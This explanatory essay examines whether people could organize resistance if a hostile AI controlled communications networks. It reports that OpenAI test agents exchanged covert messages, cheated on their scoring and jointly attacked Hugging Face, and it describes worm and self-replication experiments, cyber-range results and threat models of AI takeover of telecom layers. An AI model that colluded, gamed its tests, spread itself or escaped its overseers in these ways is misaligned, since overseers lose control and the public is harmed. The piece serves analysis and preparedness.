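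A plain optimist expects people to improvise. Someone who holds the conditional view expects unprepared strangers to fail, even if they are brave, numerous and able to carry messages by hand, because a courier they have never met can't prove who sent the message. Friends and colleagues are better off because they can recognize one another and use shared memories to verify messages. The optimist can cite past cases as evidence, while the conditional view depends on specific preparations, such as whether a particular power station has a manual shutdown and a particular committee has a code word. As *More thoughts* acknowledges, the main obstacle is that people would have to prepare before they had any evidence of a conflict.

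### What past movements can prove

The most concrete evidence that people could still organize without the networks comes from history. Resistance groups in occupied Europe sent orders by courier, and Poland's Solidarity movement continued underground after the government cut the telephones in December 1981.

However, the movements people remember are a biased sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred movements relied on couriers and ten survived. If historians know about all ten survivors but only ten of the ninety failures, half of the known movements succeeded, although the true rate was one in ten. Police archives do preserve some of the failures, but a group that dissolved because its founders never found a fourth member may have left no record. The famous successes show that organizing without safe networks is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it works.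 They also date from a time when the police needed human staff to listen to conversations.

Many of the best-known movements also had help from abroad. Allied governments sent radios, weapons and finally armies to occupied Europe, and Solidarity had supporters in the West. The Viet Cong and the Taliban, Patel's two examples, both had sanctuary across a border. A foreign ally can print, broadcast and plan where the enemy can't reach, and can supply force that a resistance lacks. If an AI controlled one country, other countries could still help in these ways. If it controlled networks everywhere, there might be no safe base. Ruthenis expects the AI to seek foreign help too, by offering to assist dictators or terrorist groups in exchange for sanctuary.

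Davidson suggests a possible substitute, an AI that sides with people. Even if every powerful AI were hostile to human control, one faction might do better by exposing the others. The commenter GideonF imagines an AI that helps people defeat two rivals in return for 80 percent of all future resources, instead of splitting them three ways with those rivals. Lukas Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer so much, or could tell which faction was telling the truth. Ruthenis objects that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tools it gave them for checking the deal. Davidson answers that people can at least back their own promises with legal institutions, which an AI breaking the law to seize power can't use.

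People who had abandoned the networks would also find it hard to reach such an ally. It would probably have to contact them through the devices they had stopped trusting, and the hostile AI could impersonate it. The lack of a safe base is therefore a serious objection to the hope of defeating an AI with worldwide control, but a much weaker one if the AI's control stops at a border.

The two sides part on five questions:

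1. How much of the world's communications could a hostile AI take over?
2. Which means of communication would people still have?
3. Could people tell genuine orders from forged ones?
4. Could organizers stay hidden from an AI that can search vast amounts of surveillance data?
5. Could slow channels bring enough people to act together in time?

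## How much of the world's communications an AI could take over

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a large group of devices hijacked by malicious software and controlled remotely, usually without their owners noticing.

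Amodei had two reasons for his forecast. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. He argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He was extrapolating from one incident and a rate of progress, and Sabin (2026) points out in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* that he gave few specifics about how the takeover would happen.

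### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some of the agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. Most of these agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

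The agents cooperated better than their designers had intended. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. But their models ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators, though the agents had also found little that helped them trick the scorer. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact what they published.

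Some experts blame the people who set up the test. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the test environment's security extremely lax in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (KSEV Radio, 2026), and the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the attack an example of negligence. Lax security may explain how the hundreds of agents got out, but they still organized an attack that nobody had asked for.

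### The critics' objections

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet runs on many separate networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to picture. Dhamani thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. That question is crucial for people trying to organize, because a botnet that knocked banks and hospitals offline could do the damage Amodei fears without reading any private messages.

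Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected that a swarm needs computing power. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its hijacked devices do simple jobs, whereas AI agents need models and powerful machines to run them. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off. If they use a freely available model, the attacker has to pay for the computing. Lee said defenders had never had such a clear constraint on a botnet.

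Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they could happen.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in a story carried by KSEV Radio that a takeover was unlikely anytime soon. He would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems, because it might then reappear in Russia after people shut it down somewhere else. But he said the smartest current models need massive data centers, and few places in the world could host them.

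Other security professionals were more worried. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. This partly answers Dhamani, since thousands of separate networks may run the same program.

### What the experiments change

Two earlier experiments had weakened Lee's and Thickstun's objections. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. The worm used an open-weight language model, one that anyone can download, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Whenever it captured a machine with such a processor, it installed another copy of the model there. Captured cameras and other devices too weak to run the model sent requests to those copies. The attacker therefore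 didn't pay for additional computing, and no provider could cut off the worm's access to the model.

Over seven days, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines on a test network of 33, which included Linux servers, Windows computers and household devices. It also read published warnings and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. These results weaken the idea that a mix of technologies protects a network by itself. But Guan and colleagues had given every machine a common, known weakness, and the worm didn't have to avoid detection.

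The evidence of copying that Thickstun wanted also existed by then. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there. Excluding runs in which it refused, a small open-weight model copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. In another trial, the same model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared the targets, each with one easily exploited flaw and no other defenses.

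The AI keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33 percent, that takes just over three attempts per copy. At the 6 percent that Air and colleagues measured for a larger model on the third machine in a chain, it takes about seventeen. Better-defended targets would require more attempts, and quick removal would leave less time to make them.

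Thickstun's point about the smartest models still holds. The leading commercial models in this experiment had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed copies of someone else's open-weight model. A worm running on stolen processors would be less capable than the best AI. But needing data centers is much less of an obstacle for a hostile AI that stays in its owner's data center and hides what it is doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without moving their models anywhere.

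The constraint Lee describes has also loosened in practice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency says these attacks now cost less largely because attackers can combine freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. It adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

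The strongest evidence of hacking skill appeared after the critics had made their case. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, is modeled on the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its designers had not planted a route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attacking ten thousand such networks would cost about $1.7 million, so cost alone would not stop a swarm that had money.

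The conditions favored the models, though. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- The institute had turned off the models' safeguards.
- Automatic protection was running, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.
- One of Windows' protections for passwords was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
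- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The result shows that a model with some access to a well-protected company network can now get through it without human guidance, which is one of the steps that Notch found missing. It doesn't show that a model could stay there for months while a security team tried to remove it, as a persistent botnet must. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (Irregular) reports that in the security company's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top "Elite" category. Dhamani's objection therefore still holds for the internet as a whole, and nobody has shown all the steps that Notch asked for.

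### From messaging apps to broadcasting

An AI would have to take over communications one layer at a time, and each layer would give it different powers.

The best evidence concerns messaging apps. In September 2026 the security company Calif published *WeWorm* (Calif, 2026), a demonstration of a worm that spread through calls on WeChat, the Chinese app for messages, payments and much else. The worm called a phone and took over its WeChat account within seconds, while the phone was still ringing. The attacker could then read and send messages, make calls and act in the owner's name. In the demonstration, the worm spread from an Android phone to an iPhone and then to another Android phone.

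Calif's team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first working attack in about two days, then took another week to turn it into a worm. Calif says AI can already do most of this work, which once took a larger team months, but people still chose the target and decided how to test it safely.

The WeChat worm could attack only someone who had the caller on their friend list, but each hijacked account gave the attacker a new set of friends to call. WeChat has more than a billion users, and Zorz (2026), in *"Zero-click" WeChat worm could hijack accounts and spread via a single call*, writes that the worm could have reached millions of devices within hours. If the number of hijacked accounts doubled every ten minutes, one account would become a billion after thirty doublings, or five hours. A real outbreak would slow down as the worm called people whose accounts were already hijacked,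 and as others declined the call.

Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, the company that runs WeChat, on July 24. By August 28, five weeks later, Tencent had changed its servers to block the attack for everyone, without users having to do anything. A worm would need far less time, though Tencent would presumably have moved faster in an outbreak. Tencent could protect everyone at once because it controlled the servers. An AI that controlled them could prevent the repair, delay messages and see who was writing to whom across the entire app.

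An AI that controlled a whole phone, rather than one app, could read the data in every app, turn on the microphone and track the owner's movements. Calif says that attackers could take over the whole device by combining the WeChat flaw with others it had found in Android and iOS. Almost all smartphones run one of those two systems, so an AI that could issue a fake Apple or Google software update might reach a large share of the world's phones. It would first have to get past the digital signatures that phones check before installing an update. In 2024, a faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, which showed how widely a single file can spread. But that was an accident, and the affected computers were already set up to accept the company's updates.

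The core of a mobile network consists of the central computers that recognize each subscriber, track roughly where each phone is, and connect calls and texts. Whoever controls it can cut off one person or a whole country, collect everyone's metadata, and read or forge ordinary text messages. End-to-end encrypted messages would stay unreadable, but many apps confirm a new login by text, so controlling texts can help an attacker take over accounts. Human hackers have done parts of this. In December 2023, Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. In 2024, the US government said that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecom companies, stolen call records, and intercepted the communications of a small number of people in politics and government.

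These cases show that mobile networks are vulnerable, but people carried out the attacks. Each operator also has its own core, so a global takeover would mean breaking into hundreds of companies, or into the few firms that supply their equipment. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to its announcement *Cyber chief* (2026), but disrupting a network is much easier than quietly controlling it.

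Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses the oceans. An AI can't cut a cable with software, but it might control the equipment at either end or the routers that direct traffic. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which announce to each other the addresses they can reach and often accept these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan's national telecom company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally drew in YouTube's traffic from much of the world, making the site unreachable for about two hours. An AI could use the same weakness to block a site or to collect metadata on the diverted traffic. But engineers at other companies would soon notice a large diversion and could route around it. Dhamani's point about disparate networks is strongest at this layer.

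Satellites matter most where cables and masts don't reach or no longer work. An AI that controlled a satellite service could cut off users and find out roughly where they were. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by Viasat. They got in through the ground network and didn't damage the satellite. Because a single company runs each service, one break-in can affect many countries, but that company can also fix the problem everywhere.

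An AI that controlled broadcasting could address a whole population at once or keep a warning off the air, but it couldn't tell from the broadcasts who was listening. Hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for several hours in 2015, mostly by damaging the computers that fed its transmissions. Some broadcasting equipment is among the simplest on this list, which makes radio a possible fallback.

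### One app and the whole internet

An app with a billion users may be more useful for stopping a resistance than a botnet of millions of devices. *阿莫迪所说的"僵尸网络"到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese article on Amodei's warning, reports that Mirai, a botnet that spread about ten years ago, peaked at more than 600,000 devices. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Such botnets can flood a website with traffic until nobody else can reach it, but a hijacked camera in a warehouse doesn't reveal what a strike committee is planning.

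A hijacked messaging account would let the AI read the account's messages even if they are encrypted, because they are decrypted at the endpoints. The AI could reach most group chats without hijacking most accounts. If it hijacked one account in ten at random, a group with ten members would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including at least one hijacked account, through which the AI could read everything the group writes and post in that member's name. With three accounts in ten, the chance would be 97 percent. A worm that spreads between friends would hit some groups several times and miss others, so the share of groups it reached would be lower at first.

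If the committees in Alton, Barrow and Calder all used that app, human control of most of the internet would hardly help them. They could move to another app if they knew about the problem. But many people keep their contacts in one place, and the AI could easily delete or contradict an announcement inside the app telling everyone to leave. Leaving is even harder where the same app also handles payments and government services.

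An AI that controlled one app would learn nothing from groups that met in person, and the company running the app could switch off calls or shut down the whole service if it discovered the attack in time. On present evidence, temporary control of many accounts in a few apps is much more plausible than lasting control of every layer. Temporary control could still be enough to break up a movement that had no other way to communicate.

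### What would settle the question

Better tests could partly answer how much of the world's communications an AI could take over. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the UK institute plans to run the next version of Zero Energy separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. That would show whether the models can break in without the head start they had by mistake. Adding a team of defenders would show how long a model could keep its access once people were looking for it.

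The deeper layers need a different test. An operator could build a copy of its mobile core, with the same equipment and staff, and let a model attack it. If the model shut the copy down, that would show only that it could block messages. It would be more worrying if the model could read and change selected texts for weeks without the staff noticing. For a worm, the most important measurement is how many working copies each copy makes before it is removed, on well-maintained machines whose owners are trying to get rid of it.

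Amodei said that an AI swarm could be capable of a takeover by September 2027. If that date passes without a visible attack, he could still be right, because a capable swarm might not have tried. A hostile AI might also have gained access to an operator's network and left it working normally, as human spies often do. A search by security teams that found no such access would be better evidence than the absence of a visible attack.

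## Which means of communication would remain

If an AI controlled the phones and the internet, people could fall back on older channels, such as couriers and radio, or on newer devices that pass messages by short-range radio. Couriers can carry large amounts of information between towns but are too slow for urgent warnings. Radio can deliver a warning at once, but the signal reveals the transmitter's location.

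The table compares the main options. The figures are rough, and those for radio depend heavily on terrain, antennas and power. A field telephone is a battery-powered set that armies connect with their own wire. In a mesh network, devices pass messages directly to one another by radio, without a central operator. LoRa, short for "long range", is low-power radio that sends very small amounts of data over several kilometers.

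| Channel | Range | Speed | Capacity | Who can listen | Who can locate the sender | Digital parts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier with a note or memorized message | Anywhere a person can travel | About 5 km/h on foot, 15 by bicycle | A few pages | Anyone who stops or bribes the courier | Anyone who can follow the courier, including by camera | None on foot or by bicycle |
| Print | As far as people carry it | Hours to days | Several pages, for thousands of readers | Anyone who finds a copy | Anyone who traces the printer or the distributors | Chips in modern printers; none in a hand-cranked duplicator |
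| Carried data (memory cards, drives) | As for a courier | As for a courier | A terabyte or more | Anyone who takes the card, unless it is encrypted | As for a courier | A computer at each end |
| Amateur handheld radio | A few km; tens of km through a relay station | Instant | Speech or short texts | Anyone in range | Anyone with several receivers nearby | Chips in most modern sets; some relays use the internet |
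| Shortwave radio | Hundreds to thousands of km | Instant | Speech or slow text | Anyone, often on other continents | Anyone with a network of distant receivers | None in old sets; software in many new ones |
| FM broadcasting | Up to about 100 km from a large mast | Instant | Speech, one way | Everyone in range | Everyone | Often the studio's computers and its link to the mast |
| Wired field telephone | Up to about 30 km | Instant | One conversation per line | Anyone who taps the wire | Anyone who follows the wire | None |
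| Bluetooth mesh | 10 to 100 m per hop | Seconds in a crowd, otherwise hours or never | Short texts | Nearby devices, if the encryption is weak | Anyone with receivers nearby | A smartphone and an app at every hop |
| LoRa mesh | 1 to 10 km per hop, more from a hilltop | Seconds to minutes | About 200 characters a message | Anyone in range who has the key | Anyone with several receivers nearby | Software in every radio, and usually a phone |

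Data carried by hand takes hours to arrive, but a large amount can arrive at once. Suppose Alton and Barrow are 60 kilometers apart and a cyclist takes four hours to ride between them with a one-terabyte memory card. That is an average of more than 500 megabits a second, faster than most home broadband. In Cuba, distributors have for years delivered about a terabyte of shows, software and news by hand every week, in a collection called El Paquete Semanal. But sending a question and getting an answer would take the cyclist eight hours. The three committees could exchange their proposals, replies and confirmations in about twelve hours of riding. That is fast enough to arrange a strike for Monday, but far too slow to cancel it at dawn that day.

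A memory card also has to go into a computer at each end, and it can carry malicious software. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread on USB drives to computers that had no internet connection. Paper can't carry malicious software, but a printed page can sometimes be traced to a printer, because many color laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page that encode the machine's serial number.

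### Listening and sending

Radio is much safer for receiving messages than for sending them, because any receiver in range can detect a transmission. A battery-powered receiver emits almost nothing detectable from a distance, so an AI would struggle to find out who had been listening.

Three receivers with accurate clocks are enough to locate a radio transmitter. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond. If a signal reaches one receiver 100 microseconds before it reaches another, the transmitter is 30 kilometers closer to the first, which places it on a curve on the map. Comparing either receiver with a third gives another curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. Shortwave transmitters are harder to locate because their signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, which makes the path length uncertain. Still, hobbyists have connected hundreds of shortwave receivers to the internet,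 with software that calculates a transmitter's location this way. An AI that controlled the internet could use them to find a transmitter without building anything.

Short transmissions give the AI less to record and any police it controls less time to arrive. The committees could send the plan by courier days ahead and use the radio only for a single agreed word on the morning of the strike.

A field telephone avoids both problems, since it sends no radio signal and contains no software. But somebody has to lay the wire, and 60 kilometers of new cable along a public road would attract attention. Field telephones suit a factory, a campus or a cluster of villages better than a national movement.

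### Radios that depend on wires

The last column of the table is the easiest to get wrong, because a radio may depend on a wired network that its users never see. On November 13, 2026, a fault in the telecommunications system of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, kept planes across the country from taking off for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*. The White House saw no indication of a "nefarious act".

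The failure behind the November national ground stop began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was installing a router as part of a change from copper wire to fiber. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the technician didn't know the main fiber line had a fault and forced the change through. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that this set off a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (Funk, 2026) notes that the same devices had been added to the FAA's network at least 68 times before without problems.

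Bohrer and D'Innocenzio explain in *Inside the FAA's Communication Breakdown* that regional control centers speak to high-altitude planes through remote radio sites, and that telecommunications lines connect the centers to those sites. A router fault could therefore interrupt controllers' conversations with pilots even if the radios were working.

The backups also failed at least some of the time. Funk reports intermittent radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional centers, at times on both the primary and the backup lines. In Hurt (2026), *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*, Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, spoke of "intermittent frequencies, intermittent radio." These accounts describe lines that cut in and out, not the failure of every backup radio, and the roughly 3,500 planes in the air all landed safely. Fortune reported a much smaller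 failure in Denver in May 2025, when controllers lost their primary and main backup frequencies for about 90 seconds and switched to an emergency frequency.

The November outage was accidental, and technicians were trying to fix it. An AI that caused an outage deliberately could also interfere with the repairs. Organizers can check their own equipment for the same weakness by unplugging the router, switching off every phone and seeing whether they can still talk. Two handheld radios that speak directly to each other will pass this test, but they may fail if they connect through a relay station that uses the internet.

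### Britain's plan for a long blackout

The BBC's plan for a long power cut is a current example of a national fallback. *What Is 'Black Sky' and Why Is the UK Preparing for Days Without Power?*, by Ruchica S, summarizes the BBC's report of November 7, 2026. If a "Black Sky" event, meaning a long and widespread blackout, cut off other services, the BBC would broadcast on FM from an emergency studio, using transmitters with generators and communications that can work without the internet. SC Media UK's *BBC develops emergency radio plan for national blackouts* adds that the studio can run for at least 72 hours, and that about 100 staff would operate it using satellite phones and read out guidance the government had prepared beforehand.

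A flood in Lancaster in December 2015 showed why this might be necessary. It cut power to about 61,000 properties, and mobile and internet connections failed widely. The Bay, a local radio station, moved upstairs from its flooded studio and stayed on the air with a generator and a single phone line.

Listeners also need radios, and the British government's Be Ready campaign, which began on October 22, advises every household to keep a battery-powered or wind-up FM radio. RadioToday's *Emergency radio advice sparks surge in sales of FM receivers* (2026) reports that only 23 percent of people have one, not counting radios in cars and phones, though one shop's radio sales rose 160 percent in a week. The guidance doesn't include an emergency frequency and advises people to write down the frequencies of the stations they use for news. In June, the BBC told a House of Lords committee that it would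 concentrate emergency information on two major frequencies.

Wind-up radios would help raise the alarm, because people could hear a warning on them even if an AI had disabled every phone. A script written on paper before the crisis would also be hard for an AI to alter.

But the BBC planned for a power cut, whereas a hostile AI could interfere with the satellite phones or imitate a familiar newsreader's voice on any transmitter it controlled. The 72 hours are also short compared with the grid operator's standard of five days for restoring power throughout Britain. And FM broadcasting carries messages only one way, from whoever holds the studio. The committees in Alton, Barrow and Calder could learn from it that something was wrong, but they couldn't use it to agree on a date.

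### Paper and copper

In October 2025, after cyberattacks had stopped production at large British companies, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged businesses to keep their emergency plans on paper, including how staff would communicate without work email. A resistance group could do the same, but phone numbers would be useless if its phones were down, so the paper should list addresses, meeting places and radio frequencies. The group would also have to hide it from the police.

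Elsewhere, modernization is removing older equipment that could serve as a fallback. Bedford called the FAA's outdated tools, including floppy disks and paper slips, a national embarrassment. They are inefficient, but the paper slips can still be used if the network fails.

Telephone companies are also retiring their copper lines. An old landline draws its power from the telephone exchange, so it works when the electricity at home is off. Its replacement runs through a broadband router, which needs its own power. Britain's phone companies are due to complete the change in January 2027, and experts cited by SC Media UK warn that it may make communication harder in a crisis.

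The loss of copper lines matters more in a blackout than it would against a hostile AI, because calls on them already pass through exchanges whose software an AI could control. The wires themselves are more useful, since an engineer could join two lines by hand at the exchange to make a private circuit for a pair of field telephones. This won't be possible after the company removes the copper.

### Mesh networks in protests

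Protesters whose governments cut the internet have often turned to apps that pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth. The best-studied is Bridgefy, which people downloaded for protests in Hong Kong, India and elsewhere. Martin Albrecht, Jorge Blasco, Rikke Bjerg Jensen and Lenka Mareková examined it in a study presented in 2021, *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests*, and found that it failed in almost every way that mattered to a protester:

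- The app sent users' identifiers unencrypted, so someone with a receiver in the crowd could record who was writing to whom.
- It didn't check identities properly, so an attacker could pose as any user to any other.
- It used an outdated method of encryption. An attacker could send altered copies of a captured message, watch how the recipient's phone reacted to each one, and gradually work out the contents.
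- One small message, built to expand enormously when a phone unpacked it, could shut down the whole network.

Bridgefy then adopted the encryption protocol that Signal uses. Albrecht, Raphael Eikenberg and Kenneth Paterson examined the app again in 2022 and found that an attacker could still read private messages by exploiting the gap between when the app checked a contact's identity and when it used the result. Dolev and Yao had found the same sort of weakness in theory four decades earlier.

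Newer apps have repeated some of these mistakes. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released a Bluetooth messenger called Bitchat in July 2025, and within days a security researcher showed that he could pose as one of a user's trusted contacts. People still used it. Bitchat's developers counted nearly 50,000 downloads in Nepal in one day in September 2025, after the country had blocked most social media. In January 2026, the Ugandan opposition leader Bobi Wine urged supporters to install it, and the authorities cut the public internet two days before the election. Iranians also turned to Bluetooth apps around the near-total shutdown that began that month.

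Download counts are weak evidence that messages arrived. Bitchat passes a message along at most seven hops. If each hop covers 50 meters, the message can travel 350 meters, which is enough to cross a crowded square but not to get from Alton to Barrow. A phone can store messages and deliver them when its owner reaches another group, but this depends on someone making the trip. Crowds also make delivery harder, because thousands of phones transmit on the same frequencies while their owners keep moving. In 2025, simulations of realistic protests for a mesh system called Amigo showed that earlier designs scaled poorly and that secure messaging among thousands of participants was still an unsolved problem.

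A mesh app is therefore a reasonable way to communicate when a government has switched off the internet but hasn't broken into people's phones. It would be much less useful against an AI that has broken into them, since every phone in the mesh is an endpoint.

LoRa devices avoid part of this problem, because a small radio with its own screen and keys doesn't need a phone. But they send only about 1,000 bits a second, so a 200-character message takes about two seconds. If 500 people within range of one another each send one message an hour, and three other devices repeat every message, each hour's messages need 4,000 seconds of airtime, more than the 3,600 available. The committees could use the channel to send a date and a code word, but it couldn't carry a whole town's conversations.

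Buyers also have to trust whoever prepared the radio. In 2025, the developers of Meshtastic, the most popular LoRa mesh software, warned that some sellers had copied a single installation onto many devices, so the devices had identical encryption keys. An outsider who knew the shared key could read private messages between the affected radios. The sellers had apparently been careless, but a hostile supplier could do the same on purpose.

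### Hezbollah's pagers

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, suffered worse from a hostile supplier. In February 2024 its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told followers to get rid of their mobile phones, which he said Israel was using to spy on them. Many members used pagers instead. This made sense as a defense against surveillance, because an ordinary pager has no camera or microphone, and it only receives short messages, so an enemy can't locate it by its signal.

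Hezbollah ordered about 5,000 pagers of one model, sold under a Taiwanese company's brand through a firm registered in Hungary. Israeli intelligence had arranged the supply and hidden a small amount of explosive in the batteries. On September 17, 2024, the pagers received a message and blew up. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded about 3,000.

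*The Washington Post* reported that Israel had begun getting the walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015 and had used them for nine years to listen to Hezbollah's conversations. The simpler equipment had therefore exposed Hezbollah to eavesdropping again.

The attack depended on particular circumstances, so it doesn't show that every device is unsafe. Hezbollah had to replace its equipment in a hurry, it bought thousands of identical devices at once, and Israel controlled the company that sold them. Israel also needed years of preparation and people who could build the explosives and set up the companies. An AI would have to recruit such people or already control a factory. It would find it much harder to sabotage a mixture of old radios stored in attics since before the AI existed, and this kind of attack doesn't apply to paper or to a conversation in a field. Organizers who want radios could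 reduce the risk by getting them early, from many sources, and opening a few to look inside.

### When governments cut the networks

People's own government might also switch off the networks. An AI needs connections between computers to spread, so cutting those connections is one of the few ways to slow it down quickly.

Gruetzemacher sorts such emergencies into three levels of severity. At the mildest level, officials isolate particular systems and watch more closely. At the middle level, where an AI is deliberately resisting control, they divide the network into separate pieces or shut it down. At the most severe level, they turn off electric power and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Even the middle response would do extreme harm, since losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe.

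Gruetzemacher credits a RAND team with a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasizes readying organizations and coordinating the many parties involved. In a separate RAND analysis from 2025, Michael Vermeer looked at ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide, including shutting down the internet and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse from such a detonation can destroy electronics across a wide area, so it would also threaten many of the radio transmitters that people would need afterward.

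A shutdown would disrupt communication for everyone who relied on the network, including people trying to help. How much they lost would depend on where officials cut it. If officials cut a country's links abroad but kept its domestic network running, people in Alton could still telephone Calder. But if the AI already had copies inside the country, it could keep listening to both towns.

The networks might stay off for a long time. Gruetzemacher argues that officials must remove the AI before they reconnect anything, or they will face the same problem again. Finding every dormant copy could take far longer than the 72 hours that the BBC's supplies would last. A government that plans to cut the networks therefore needs a way to keep explaining itself and giving instructions to the public for weeks, and its officials need a way to talk to one another.

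A government's shutdown would look much like an AI's attack to the public. The three towns had considered a standing rule to strike if the phones failed for two days. Under that rule, if the government cut the phones to contain the AI, every town would strike against the government just when it needed power workers and engineers at their posts. An AI that knew of the rule could try to provoke the shutdown by leaving evidence that it had spread further than it had. A better rule would be for people to gather in their meeting halls when the phones failed and listen to the radio before deciding anything, provided they could tell that the voice on the radio was genuine.

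## Telling genuine orders from forged ones

During the Second World War, British officers had to judge whether radio messages from the occupied Netherlands came from free agents or from prisoners. They judged wrongly for about two years, deceived by an operation the Germans called the Englandspiel, or "England game".

The agents worked for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organization that armed resistance groups in occupied Europe. On the night of November 6, 1941, it parachuted in two Dutchmen, the saboteur Thijs Taconis and his radio operator, Huub Lauwers. According to The Independent, an informer betrayed Lauwers, and the Germans captured him on March 6, 1942. Hermann Giskes of German military intelligence then made him keep transmitting.

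Lauwers went along with it because he expected London to notice. SOE's operators put deliberate errors into their messages as a security check, and a message without them meant that the Germans had caught the sender. Lauwers later said his check was a mistake in every sixteenth letter, and that he had convinced his captors it was a misspelling of "stop". London overlooked the missing check and told him to receive another agent, whom the Germans captured when he landed on March 27.

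More agents followed, and the Germans used their radios too. In November 1943 Giskes counted 11 radio links with London, according to the CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), a research note on the original German papers. The Germans captured 54 agents sent from England, and 50 of them died, most in the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

London had plenty of warning:

- Message after message lacked its checks. London even reminded one operator to use his, which told the Germans that such checks existed.
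- Lauwers worked the letters CAU and GHT into the beginning and end of his messages.
- The Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes, although agents in other countries made many. Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, concluded that German cryptographers were writing them at a desk.
- Marks sent a garbled message that he thought only a professional could decipher, and the supposed agent answered it.
- Whenever London recalled an agent, some calamity kept him from leaving.
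- British planes reached the Dutch drop zones unopposed and came under fire on the way home. The air force lost 12 of them in less than a year.

Most of what is known about Marks's part in this comes from his own later account. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but his superiors took months to act.

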